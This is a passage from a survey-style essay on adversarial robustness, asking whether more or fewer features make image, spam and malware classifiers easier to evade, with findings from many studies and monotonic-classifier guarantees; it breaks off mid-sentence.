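Trained networks no longer have random weights, so the evidence for them is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and enlarged the images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained separate networks at each size, all with the same number of parameters. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d after training, so the networks for larger images were easier to attack.

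Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack has already altered, weakened this effect. With stronger training attacks, the growth with √d flattened and eventually disappeared, at about the point where accuracy began to suffer. The experimenters then repeated the comparison with real photographs, 256 pixels a side, and shrunken copies of them. Adversarial training gave a much better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-sized photographs than on the small ones. This is evidence that keeping all the inputs and training against attacks is a better defence than restricting the inputs.

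Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, also on real images, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They trained 192 networks on pictures of vegetable seeds, food, and the output of ten image generators, where the task was to name the generator. They shrank each picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, and used four types of network, with and without defences. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel at which 90% of attacks succeeded. This change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated images between the smallest and largest sizes.

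This change is smaller per pixel but larger in total. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so if the Euclidean length of the attack had stayed the same, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. It fell by less, so the length grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.6, depending on the collection. Some undefended networks did become easier to fool even when measured by total length. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the mean squared change on the generated images fell about 130-fold, so the length of the attack nearly halved.

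Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined a purely geometric explanation. In a space with many dimensions, most of an evenly spread cloud of points lies close to the edge of any large region, so several theorists have concluded that every classifier must be vulnerable there. Their argument requires each class of images to be spread fairly evenly, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the volume each class occupies shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. At such small volumes, the theorists' lower limit on the probability of a successful attack falls below zero and is uninformative. Vulnerability per pixel rises with dimension, but this explanation does not fit real images, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open.

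### Directions the data never uses

Copying pixels adds features but no new ways for images to differ. The ambient dimension of the data is the number of features, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways real inputs vary. The handwritten digits in MNIST, another standard dataset, have 784 pixels each, but estimates of their intrinsic dimension range from about 13 to 38.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) explains how directions missing from the training data can leave a network open to attack. Training adjusts the weights of a first-layer neuron by adding or subtracting multiples of the training inputs. If no training input extends in some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random starting values. For example, if a neural-network spam filter counts a word that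 occurs in none of its training emails, the weights on that word stay random, and a spammer who inserts the word can shift the score.

They prove this for a network with one hidden layer and data confined to a flat subspace. Let d be the number of inputs and ℓ the number of directions that the data never uses. With high probability, the part of the score's gradient that lies in the unused directions has a length of at least

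√( kℓ / 2md )

where k of the m hidden neurons are active for the input in question. If ℓ is many times larger than m, an attack whose length is proportional to √(d/ℓ) can flip the label, and the same change works on many different inputs. The larger the share of directions that the data leaves empty, the smaller the attack needs to be.

This vulnerability can be reduced without dropping any features. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights help, as does an L2 penalty, which pulls unused weights towards zero during training. If all of a linear filter's weights started at zero, the unseen word's weight would stay there, and the word could not affect the filter's output.

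Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover random weights cannot be the main cause, because their influence would vanish if training ran to completion. In their model, each cluster of inputs is slightly displaced in the otherwise unused directions, and the network learns weights from these displacements even though they carry none of the real signal. The network still labels normal inputs correctly, but as the gap g between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions grows, the Euclidean length of a sufficient attack falls and then levels off, while its L-infinity size goes to zero. If the displacements are as large as the theorem's assumptions allow, the L-infinity size shrinks roughly as √(log g / g).

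Their experiments fit the theory. Adding a plain grey border to MNIST digits made networks easier to attack, and wider borders made them easier still, although the border was the same in every image and so carried no information about the digit. They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. By one estimate, the images' intrinsic dimension stayed at around 30 while the number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 307,200. Accuracy was about 99% at each size, but the networks for larger images were more vulnerable to attacks of a given L-infinity size.

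One of their simulations fits poorly with the claim that every added feature is a lever, because raising the intrinsic dimension made the network more robust when the ambient dimension was fixed at 2,000. In this account, the harm comes from features that add a direction without adding real variation. A feature that carries new information raises both dimensions by one, so the gap between them stays the same.

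In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how much images can vary while a classifier still assigns them to the same class. They started from random noise, altered it until the network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 dimensions by the same measure and about 20 by another. A region that extends through so many dimensions passes close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it.

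Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions withstood attacks better. The figure of 3,060 may partly reflect the method, because a search that starts from random noise and stops as soon as the network is confident will keep much of the noise's variety. The comparison also varied the networks rather than the number of inputs, so it is better evidence of how well training closes off unused directions than of how many features a designer should supply.

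### Predictive but fragile

A designer could drop features that carry no information and lose nothing. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks are also vulnerable through useful information. They use "feature" more broadly, for any function that turns an input into a number, including patterns across many pixels that a network discovers for itself, so "pattern" is a less confusing word here.

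With labels y of +1 and −1, a pattern is useful if it points to the right label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Some patterns are predictive but fragile, meaning that they stop being predictive when an attacker manipulates the input. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for predicting correctly, so it uses fragile patterns as readily as robust ones. This is the best reason to expect that retraining on more features will give attackers more levers. But whether a pattern is fragile depends on which changes the attacker can make, so the claim does not apply to every feature. In a spam filter, the word "thanks" is fragile because any spammer can type it. The age of an account may be just as predictive, and it remains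 so under attack if the spammer cannot alter it.

To show that fragile patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly so that a network would assign it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looked wrong. They trained fresh networks on this set and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

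| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, everything a person could see in the images pointed consistently to the wrong answer, so the networks must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what they learned worked on normal images. Unlike the unneeded features that Wang and colleagues describe, these fragile patterns cannot be removed without losing accuracy. However, Ilyas and colleagues add that in some settings a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training fails to find it.

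In a second experiment, which comes closer to feature selection, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the patterns used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was considerably more robust than usual, which suggests that removing fragile patterns from the data is itself a defence.

This second result has held up less well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. Against changes of up to 8/255 of a pixel's range, the network trained on the rebuilt images was only 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images. According to their analysis, the filtering left some fragile patterns in the rebuilt images.

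They also dispute that fragile patterns explain every attack. For each altered image, they checked whether four other networks, identical except for their random starting weights, also changed their output. If the others' outputs barely changed, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of one network rather than a pattern in the data. When the permitted change was small, such quirks accounted for a sizeable share of successful attacks, while larger changes mostly worked through fragile patterns. In a separate test, they built attacks to fool only one network. About 86% of those images went back to their original label after a random flip, crop, rotation or colour shift of the kind used in training, compared with under 5% for ordinary attacks. A designer cannot remove this kind of weakness by dropping a fragile pattern, because no pattern in the data causes it.

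## The case that more features make evasion harder

Each added feature gives the attacker something else to manipulate, but it also helps the designer. A malicious input usually shows several signs of being malicious, and a classifier that measures more of them can give it a higher initial score without relying heavily on any one. The attacker then has more evidence to remove. On this view, dropping features is the risky choice because it makes the decision depend on only a few of them.

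### Outvoting the evidence

Suppose a classifier has d features, each +1 if it points to "malicious" and −1 if it points to "legitimate". If every feature has a weight of 1 and the constant b is zero, the score is the number of features pointing to "malicious" minus the number pointing to "legitimate", so the classifier takes a majority vote.

If all d features of an input point to "malicious", its score is d. Each feature the attacker flips lowers the score by 2, so after k flips the score is d − 2k, which is below zero only if k > d/2. The attacker therefore has to flip 6 of 10 features, or 51 of 100. The larger set requires many more flips, even though each feature is as easy to flip as before and the attacker has ten times as many to choose from.

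This is compatible with the proof that giving the attacker another feature to change never increases the minimum change needed for evasion, because that proof applies to a fixed starting score. Here the score rises from 10 to 100. In the dual-norm formula, the score m and the size of the weights both grow with d, and which grows faster depends on how one measures the attacker's change.

| Cost | Value for d features | 10 features | 100 features |
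|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | just over d/2 | 6 | 51 |
| L1 | d / 1 | 10 | 100 |
| L2 | d / √d | 3.2 | 10 |
| L-infinity | d / d | 1 | 1 |

The last three rows treat the features as continuous. The L-infinity cost stays the same as features are added, because an attacker who can change every feature slightly benefits from the new ones as much as the designer does. Such redundancy protects against a spammer, for whom each changed word is extra work, but not against someone who can slightly alter every pixel of an image. Much of the evidence for the lever view comes from images.

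The features of a real input rarely all agree, but the argument doesn't require them to. If 70% of the features point to "malicious", the score is 0.4d and the attacker has to flip 3 features out of 10 or 21 out of 100. The argument does require the added features to be informative. If 90 features that are equally likely to point either way are added to the 10 unanimous ones, then on average the score stays at 10 and 6 flips are still enough, and the attacker can now choose them from about 55 features instead of 10.

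The argument also holds only if the weights are fairly even. Suppose one of the 10 features in the earlier example has a weight of 5.5 and the other nine have 0.5 each. The weights still add up to 10, so a unanimous input still scores 10, but flipping the heavy feature subtracts 11, so one change is enough to evade the classifier.

Whether training spreads the weight depends partly on how it penalises large weights. Suppose "cheap", "discount", "bargain" and "sale" always occur together in the training emails and between them deserve a weight of 2.0. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is 1 if each word gets 0.5 and 4 if one word gets everything, so minimising it spreads the weight evenly. The Lasso penalty is 2.0 either way, so it doesn't determine the split. A selection method that discards redundant words leaves a single word with the full 2.0. If an email contains all four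 words and scores 1.5, the spammer can get it past the restricted classifier by removing that one word, but has to remove all four to get it past the full classifier. Discarding the three redundant words therefore loses no accuracy but makes the email easier to disguise.

### Training for missing features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) built this kind of redundancy into training. They wanted a classifier that still works after the worst possible loss of up to K features from each input, where a lost feature's value becomes zero. They were considering accidents as well as attacks, since a word that marks spam this month may vanish next month, and a camera's pixels can die.

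Their starting point is the support vector machine (SVM), which in its linear form looks for a boundary with a safety margin on both sides. Let y be +1 for a malicious input and −1 for a legitimate one. The SVM's hinge loss is 1 − y·g(x), or zero if that is negative, so an input incurs no loss only if it lies on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size. Globerson and Roweis replace this with the loss that remains after an opponent has deleted K features. The opponent's best choice is easy to find. The product y·wⱼ·xⱼ is what feature j contributes to the right answer, so the opponent deletes the K features with the largest products. If those products add up to s, the worst-case loss is

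max( 0, 1 − y·g(x) + s )

Training minimises the sum of these losses plus the usual L2 penalty on the weights.

The five-word spam filter gave a score of 3.0 to an email containing "winner" and "free". With K = 1, the opponent deletes "winner", the score falls to 1.0, and the loss is still zero. With K = 2, the opponent deletes both words, the score falls to −0.5, and the loss is 1.5. Training would normally respond by shifting weight onto other words in the email, but it can't if the filter counts none of them. The filter then cannot distinguish the email with both words deleted from one that never contained them. No training method can make a restricted classifier detect an attack after the opponent removes every feature the classifier could use to distinguish it.

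Each training example has its own worst case, but Globerson and Roweis turn the whole problem into a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation that software solves efficiently. The program has roughly n × d variables for n examples and d features, compared with n + d for an ordinary SVM. They considered it feasible for about a thousand examples and a thousand features.

They tested the method on two collections of email, one public with 57 terms and one from an author's own mailbox with 185, training on only 50 messages each time. On the public collection, it made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even before they deleted any terms, perhaps because the SVM had overfitted. On the mailbox, it did better than the SVM when they deleted up to about 20 terms. Beyond that, both classifiers made as many errors as always guessing the more common class would. In a third test, they deleted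 up to 150 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, using pairs of digits that are hard to tell apart, and the method's error rate again rose more slowly than the SVM's.

In the digit test, however, they deleted pixels at random, which is less damaging than an attacker's deliberate choices would be. The best setting of K was also well below the number of pixels they removed (about 25 for 50 deletions, for the one pair they describe in detail). The method accounts for spammers hiding words but not adding them. They also did not compare larger and smaller feature sets. Their results support one premise of the case for large feature sets, that depending on a few features is dangerous, but do not show that larger sets make evasion harder.

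### Spreading the weight

*Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) gives similar advice. Spammers have a fair idea of which words are most telling. A linear classifier gives those words the largest weights, so changing a handful of them has a large effect on its output. Kolcz and Teo therefore suggest limiting the influence of the strongest features and giving the weaker ones more weight than the training data alone would justify, though this may reduce accuracy on unaltered emails.

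One of their methods trains many linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and averages the weights. When a subset leaves out "winner", training relies on weaker words instead, so their weights rise. The averaged classifier still uses every feature and runs no slower than a single linear classifier.

To say how evenly a classifier spreads its weight, one needs a measure. Zhang and colleagues give the following formula for weight evenness:

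E = 2/(d − 1) × [ d − (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_d) ]

Here S_k is the share of the total absolute weight held by the k heaviest features. E is 1 if all the weights are equal in size and 0 if one feature has all the weight. In the five-word filter, S_1 through S_5 are 0.33, 0.58, 0.75, 0.88 and 1. They add up to 3.55, so E = 2/4 × (5 − 3.55), or about 0.73.

Such a measure is attractive because it can be computed from the weights alone, without simulating an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could stand in for a direct measure of how hard a classifier is to evade, which is much slower to calculate. They trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 emails each and compared the evenness of each one with the average number of words a spammer would have to change to evade it. The correlation was almost zero, which they had not expected. They suggest this may be because evenness ignores how the data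 are distributed.

Changing the constant in the five-word filter from −0.5 to −2.5 leaves the evenness at 0.73, but the email with "winner" and "free" then scores only 1.0, and removing "winner" is enough to get it through. Evenness describes only the weights w, while the difficulty of evasion depends just as much on the starting score m. Evenness can also overstate how well the weights are spread. The 10-feature classifier with one weight of 5.5 has an evenness of 0.5, which seems high for a classifier that fails after one flip.

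I would not read the near-zero correlation as a refutation of even weights, though.

The 200 classifiers may have differed little in how even their weights were, in which case their other differences would have hidden the effect of evenness. Experiments in which researchers deliberately make the weights even are a better test.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) reports such experiments and explains when even weights are the right goal. The explanation relies on a theorem from robust optimisation. Under mild conditions, training an SVM against the worst changes of a given total size is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, and the penalty is the dual of the norm that measures the changes. If the L1 norm measures the attacker's changes, the right penalty is on the largest weight, max|wᵢ|.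 Raising a smaller weight to the size of the largest doesn't increase this penalty, so strong regularisation tends to make all the weights equal in size. If the L-infinity norm measures the changes, the right penalty is the Lasso penalty, which favours zero weights.

So the best linear defence is to weight all features evenly if a spammer wants to change few words, but to use only some features if an attacker can change every one slightly. I think this difference explains much of the disagreement about feature sets.

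Demontis and colleagues confirmed the first half on emails, using 200 words as features, and on PDF files, using 114 keyword counts. Their attackers knew the classifier completely and changed as few features as possible. The SVM with a penalty on its largest weight resisted evasion best.

Demontis and colleagues also tried a mixture of the two penalties, which set many more weights to zero while keeping a reasonable level of security, so a designer can drop some features without losing most of the protection. On the PDF files, this classifier was harder to evade than a standard SVM, even though its weights were less even by a simpler measure, the average absolute weight divided by the largest. They attribute the mismatch to the attack, because their attacker could only add keywords, while the evenness measure assumes that changes can go in either direction.

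*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* points the same way.

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) compares several classifiers in a spam experiment with 1,000 words. All of them did very well on unaltered emails, but only two held up better than the rest under attack. The paper attributes this to their more uniform weights, which meant the attacker had to change more words.

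### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, varied the number of features. They took 20,000 emails in chronological order, trained on the first half and tested on the second. They used information gain to select dictionaries of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, and trained two linear classifiers on each, an SVM and a logistic regression. Their simulated spammer knew every weight and could add or misspell any word, up to a fixed number per email. As in the greedy search, the spammer changed the usable words with the heaviest weights first.

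Before any attack, the eight classifiers performed almost identically, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to use 20,000 words instead of 1,000. Under attack, the classifiers' performance differed greatly, and the logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength. Zhang and colleagues cite this work and four other studies as evidence that feature selection can weaken security without affecting accuracy.

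The benefit was much smaller than in the majority vote, where twenty times as many features required about twenty times as many flips. Here every classifier failed completely once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words, whatever the size of its dictionary. This may be because the spammer never gets past the 50 usable words with the largest weights, so another 10,000 words help only if training on them reduces those weights. The type of classifier also mattered, since the SVM with the same 20,000 words was clearly easier to evade than the logistic regression.

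Another experiment in the same paper suggests that attackers don't always have to overcome every piece of evidence. Biggio, Fumera and Roli examined a system that identifies people by combining a fingerprint score with a face score, which many people assumed an impostor could fool only by faking both. At a setting where the system should accept one impostor in a thousand, a perfect fake of the face alone raised that rate to 10%, and a perfect fake of the fingerprint alone raised it to about 70%. They acknowledge that perfect fakes are a pessimistic assumption, but one fake was often enough because a very strong fingerprint match could outweigh a poor face match.

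### Swapping in a dropped word

Attackers can often achieve the same end in more than one way. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", and a malicious script can copy a file with either of two commands. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) argue that feature selection makes such swaps especially effective.

Suppose that a spam filter trained on all the words gives "money" a weight of 1.1 and "cash" 0.9. A selection method treats the two words as redundant and keeps only "money", which gets a weight of 1.6 after retraining. A spam email contains "money" and scores 1.0 under either filter. If the spammer replaces "money" with "cash", the restricted filter gives the new word no weight, so the score drops by 1.6 to −0.6 and the email gets through. Under the full filter, the score drops by only 0.2, to 0.8, and the email stays blocked.

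Ordinary distance measures overstate what this costs the spammer. They count two changed words, the same as for deleting "money" and adding something irrelevant, although the message has lost nothing. Li and Vorobeychik therefore group the features into equivalence classes of acceptable substitutes. For each feature i that the attacker changes, the cost is

aᵢ × min over j of |x′ⱼ − xᵢ|

where aᵢ is the importance of the feature to the attacker, and j runs over the features in the same class that have changed, including i itself. Deleting "money" outright costs aᵢ. Replacing it with "cash" costs nothing, because the substitute now has the value 1 that "money" had before. In simulations on a public collection of emails from the company Enron, attacks were much cheaper by this measure, and the gap widened as the classes grew.

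Li and Vorobeychik then varied the number of features on three datasets: the Enron emails, another spam collection and a set of internet advertisements. They ranked the features by how much their frequency differed between malicious and legitimate examples and kept between 5 and 1,000 of them, depending on the dataset. They trained four kinds of classifier, including naive Bayes and neural networks. Each simulated attacker had a limited number of trial messages and a limit on how much it could change the original message. If it found no version within those limits that got past the classifier, it sent the original.

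Without an attacker, the error rate was usually lowest at a moderate number of features. With an attacker, the lowest point tended to move to a larger number, whether or not substitutions were free. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the errors, and substitution increased the errors further. Total error includes both ordinary mistakes and successful attacks, so these results are directly relevant to a designer choosing how many features to use. They show that the best number of features tends to be higher under attack, but not that adding features always helps.

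The first of their two remedies is to train on the classes instead of the words. A single feature then records whether any member of the class is present, so swapping "money" for "cash" doesn't change it. This often did significantly better on the Enron emails than two existing methods designed for adversarial settings. It did relatively poorly on the other spam collection, although even an ordinary SVM had a fairly low error rate there. The remedy reduces the number of features, which fits poorly with the view that having many features is protective in itself. However, every word still counts towards the score, whereas feature selection had left some words out.

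The second remedy treats the problem as a game in which the designer moves first and the attackers respond. If F(x; w) is the attacker's best version of the message x against the weights w, and ℓ is the hinge loss, the designer minimises

α × (sum of ℓ over legitimate messages) + (1 − α) × (sum of ℓ over the attackers' versions F(x; w)) + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

The constant α sets the relative importance of false alarms and missed attacks. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible because every attacker has a vast number of possible responses. Li and Vorobeychik group the attackers into 100 clusters and start with a small list of attacks. They find the best classifier against that list, compute new attacks on that classifier, add them to the list, and repeat until they find no new attacks.

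This did much better than all the alternatives on all three datasets. It also may be the best single piece of evidence for keeping more features. The last term in the formula, the Lasso penalty, discourages the use of extra features, yet the best classifier gave nonzero weights to more features as Li and Vorobeychik allowed the attackers more trial messages.

Neither a full feature set nor a list of equivalents protects against a substitute that nobody foresaw, such as a fresh misspelling.

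### Networks that use too little of their input

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, accept that a neural network can become more vulnerable as its number of inputs grows, but they attribute this to the network using too little of the information in those inputs. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) restate the argument in *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. Their main result is that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best possible, where d is the number of inputs.

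The majority vote suggests where this figure comes from. Suppose that every malicious input consists of d values of +1 and every legitimate one of d values of −1. The two points are 2√d apart, so an attacker must move an input a Euclidean distance of √d to evade a classifier that picks the nearer point. A classifier that uses only the first feature also labels both points correctly, but the attacker can evade it by moving the input a distance of 1. With 100 features, evading the classifier that uses all of them takes ten times that distance.

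Gao and colleagues prove that a network can end up with the equivalent of such a classifier, though nobody would choose one on purpose. In their main example, a random matrix mixes d hidden bits, each +1 or −1, so that each of an input's d features is a weighted sum of all the bits. The label is the last bit. Each bit's weights form a column of the matrix with a length of about √d. Flipping only the last bit changes the label and moves the input by twice that bit's column. They show that any two inputs with different labels are very likely to be at least some fixed multiple of √d apart.

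A linear network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 for all 2^d inputs must respond to the last bit and ignore the other d − 1. Its score can therefore depend only on the one direction in d dimensions that is perpendicular to all the other imprints. Most of the last bit's imprint lies in other directions. The part along this direction has a typical length of about 1 however large d is, and moving the input that far along it is enough to reach the boundary. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network uses only a small part of the evidence that separates the classes.

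In 50 training runs of linear networks with 12 inputs, 20 networks labelled every training example correctly, and 18 of those had learned nearly the direction that the theory predicts. Attacks on these 18 needed, on average, 0.36 of the change that the optimal classifier could withstand, close to the predicted 0.33. A local version of the calculation gave about 0.33 for networks with curved boundaries. With 17 inputs, gradient attacks on networks with curved boundaries succeeded with changes about 15% of the length of the last bit's imprint.

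These are small, artificial problems. In the 12-input runs, Gao and colleagues also made the other bits' imprints five times as large, which doesn't change the theoretical prediction but probably makes a network more likely to learn the predicted direction. They report that feature compression also explains successful attacks on networks trained on handwritten digits and photographs, where they had to approximate the unknown optimal classifier.

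Both accounts allow for vulnerability to rise with dimension, but they measure it against different things. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point to the size of the gradient, whose L1 norm grows because the attacker has more inputs to change. Gao and colleagues point to the gradient's angle, which is poorly aligned with the direction that separates the classes, so an attacker can take a shorter path across the decision boundary. In their example, the Euclidean length of a successful attack stays about the same as d grows, while the robustness that a better classifier could have had increases. The stable attack length fits the finding of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that extra inputs give no advantage under a fixed L2 budget.

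The two accounts therefore imply different remedies. If extra inputs give an attacker more to manipulate, the designer should remove some. If compression causes the fragility, removing inputs lowers the best achievable robustness and leaves the network about as fragile as before, so the designer should get the network to use more of the inputs it already has. For the same reason, Gao and colleagues object to removing fragile patterns from the training data, as Ilyas and colleagues tried to do. A pattern that looks fragile may be part of a robust one, and a robust classifier may need it.

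However, the theorem does not guarantee that simply adding measurements will make a classifier harder to evade. The network in the example already receives all d inputs but bases its decision on a single direction. Giving it more inputs would raise the best achievable robustness without making the network itself any harder to attack.

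## The case that what matters is which features the attacker can change

The arguments for small and for large feature sets mostly assume that the attacker can change any feature. A third view is that the number of features matters less than which ones the attacker can change, and in which direction.

Suppose the spammer in the five-word example can add words but not remove any. The email with "winner" and "free" scores 3.0, and only the three words with negative weights can lower that score. If the designer sets those weights to zero, nothing the spammer adds will get the email through. Even if the filter counted another 10,000 words, the email would stay blocked as long as none of them had a negative weight.

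### A guarantee with no budget

A classifier is monotonic if its score never falls when a feature value rises. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature is at least as large in x′ as in x. Then g is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies g(x) ≤ g(x′)

A linear classifier is monotonic exactly when it has no negative weights.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove a guarantee that covers real programs as well as feature vectors. They start from a list M of the transformations an attacker can apply to a program, and write z ≤_M z′ if some sequence of them, however long, turns program z into z′. A detector is robust if no such sequence changes its label from "malicious" to "legitimate". Two conditions are enough for this:

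1. No transformation lowers a feature: z ≤_M z′ implies φ(z) ≤ φ(z′).
2. The classifier g is monotonic.

For the proof, suppose the detector catches z, so g(φ(z)) ≥ 0, and the attacker turns z into z′. By the first condition, φ(z) ≤ φ(z′), and by the second, g(φ(z)) ≤ g(φ(z′)). Then g(φ(z′)) ≥ 0, so the detector catches z′ too.

The proof puts no limit on how much the attacker changes, so these attackers cannot evade the detector by making more changes. It also doesn't depend on how many features there are. However, it covers only malware that the detector catches before the attacker changes it, and only the transformations in M.

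The first condition is stricter than it looks, because an attacker who only adds content can still lower a proportion. If 300 of a file's 1,000 bytes are zeros, appending 1,000 nonzero bytes leaves the count of zeros at 300 but lowers their share from 30% to 15%. Gimenez and colleagues point out that the EMBER feature set contains histograms with this weakness.

They also argue for the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier if the designer may choose new features. The simplest version uses one feature, which is 1 if the original detector labels the program malicious and 0 if not. Since the detector is robust, no transformation in M can change this feature from 1 to 0, and the rule "malicious if the feature is 1" is monotonic. Their own proof uses scores instead of labels, which requires a slightly stronger assumption than their definition of robustness,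 because a robust detector's score may fall as long as it stays above the threshold. A designer who considers only monotonic classifiers therefore doesn't rule out any robust detector. But this construction doesn't help the designer find good features, because computing its single feature requires already having a robust detector.

### Sorting features by direction

The idea of choosing features this way is older. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) started with about 200,000 yes-or-no features of Windows programs and considered whether an attacker could easily switch each kind only on, only off, in both directions, or not at all. They dropped the features that could easily be switched in both directions, which included the network addresses a program contacts, and kept the other three kinds, which suit a monotonic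 classifier.

If the attacker can only switch a feature off, its values need to be reversed. For example, anyone can strip Microsoft's signature from a program, but a malware writer would struggle to obtain one. Incer and colleagues therefore set the signature feature to 1 when the signature is missing, so the attacker can only raise it.

Other features needed rebuilding. A program can load a library when it starts or later while it runs, and an attacker can easily swap one for the other, so a single feature replaced the two. Another single feature, recording whether the program uses any packer (a tool that hides a program's contents), replaced the separate features for each packer. An attacker can easily change packers, but going without one might expose the malware to ordinary antivirus software.

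This still left about 100,000 features. On five test dates between 2013 and 2014, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, with false alarms on 1.0% of harmless programs. An ordinary classifier using all the features detected 74.6%, with false alarms on 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". The comparison does not show how much of this difference comes from dropping half the features and how much from the monotonic constraint. They also didn't simulate any attacks, so the security of their classifier depends on whether they sorted the features correctly.

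They recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a program if either did. One such pair detected 73% of malware with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier caught 56% by itself, and an attacker could not disguise those programs with any of the easy changes. The ordinary classifier caught another 17%, which an attacker could still disguise. Using the full feature set did not weaken the guarantee here, because the ordinary classifier could add detections but not cancel them.

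### Forty features against several thousand

Gimenez and colleagues did simulate attacks. They picked 40 features by hand that are difficult to change without a program's source code, or difficult to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. They trained six types of model separately on these features and on the several thousand features of EMBER. For each model, they ran eight automated attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malware samples that the model had detected.

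In the table, robustness is the share of the 200 samples that none of the attacks disguised. AUC, which measures accuracy without an attack, is the probability that the model scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Robustness, 40 features | Robustness, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | AUC, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 93.5% | 0% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
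| Random forest | 98.5% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Boosted trees | 99.0% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 97.5% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 100% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 92.7% |
| Neural network | 100% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| Monotonic neural network | 100% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 87.4% |

Every model was more robust with the 40 hand-picked features. Nearest neighbours, which labels a file according to the most similar training examples, improved the most. It failed on every sample with EMBER but withstood the attack on 93.5% with the hand-picked features. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise, because its robustness rose from 81.0% to 98.5% while its AUC fell by only 1.6 points.

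The two sets differ in how easily an attacker can change their features, as well as in size. The experiment didn't include a set of 40 easily changed features or a set of several thousand that are hard to change, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.

The monotonic models help separate the two conditions of the proof. With EMBER, whose features an attacker can lower, the monotonic models were no more robust than the ordinary ones, and the monotonic network was less robust than its ordinary counterpart. With the 40 features, the monotonic constraint produced perfect robustness, as expected from the theory, but the ordinary network also resisted all eight attacks and was far more accurate. However, those attacks are only a sample of what M allows, and the ordinary network has no guarantee against the rest.

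Another test in the same paper suggests that a larger set of features can do just as well. Gimenez and colleagues collected 1,033 examples of altered malware and dropped every EMBER feature whose value had decreased in any of them. This removed nearly all the byte and string features but kept between 30% and 100% of every other category, which probably left hundreds of features. A random forest trained on them resisted every attack and had an AUC of 95.2%, beating the 40-feature forest on both measures. The altered examples came from the same software package as the test attacks, though, so the result is only weak evidence of how the forest would handle unfamiliar attacks.

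### Combining features that are fragile alone

Dropping every feature that an attacker can lower wastes information, because a combination of those features can be safe even when the individual features are not. Li and Vorobeychik's classes of substitutes show this. Swapping "money" for "cash" lowers the count of "money" but not the total count of the two words.

Gimenez and colleagues designed a framework called ERDALT to learn such combinations from examples of attacks. For each attack, it records the perturbation vector δ, the difference between the features after and before the change. For the swap above, δ is −1 for "money" and +1 for "cash". A first layer L, which can only add up weighted features, learns to satisfy

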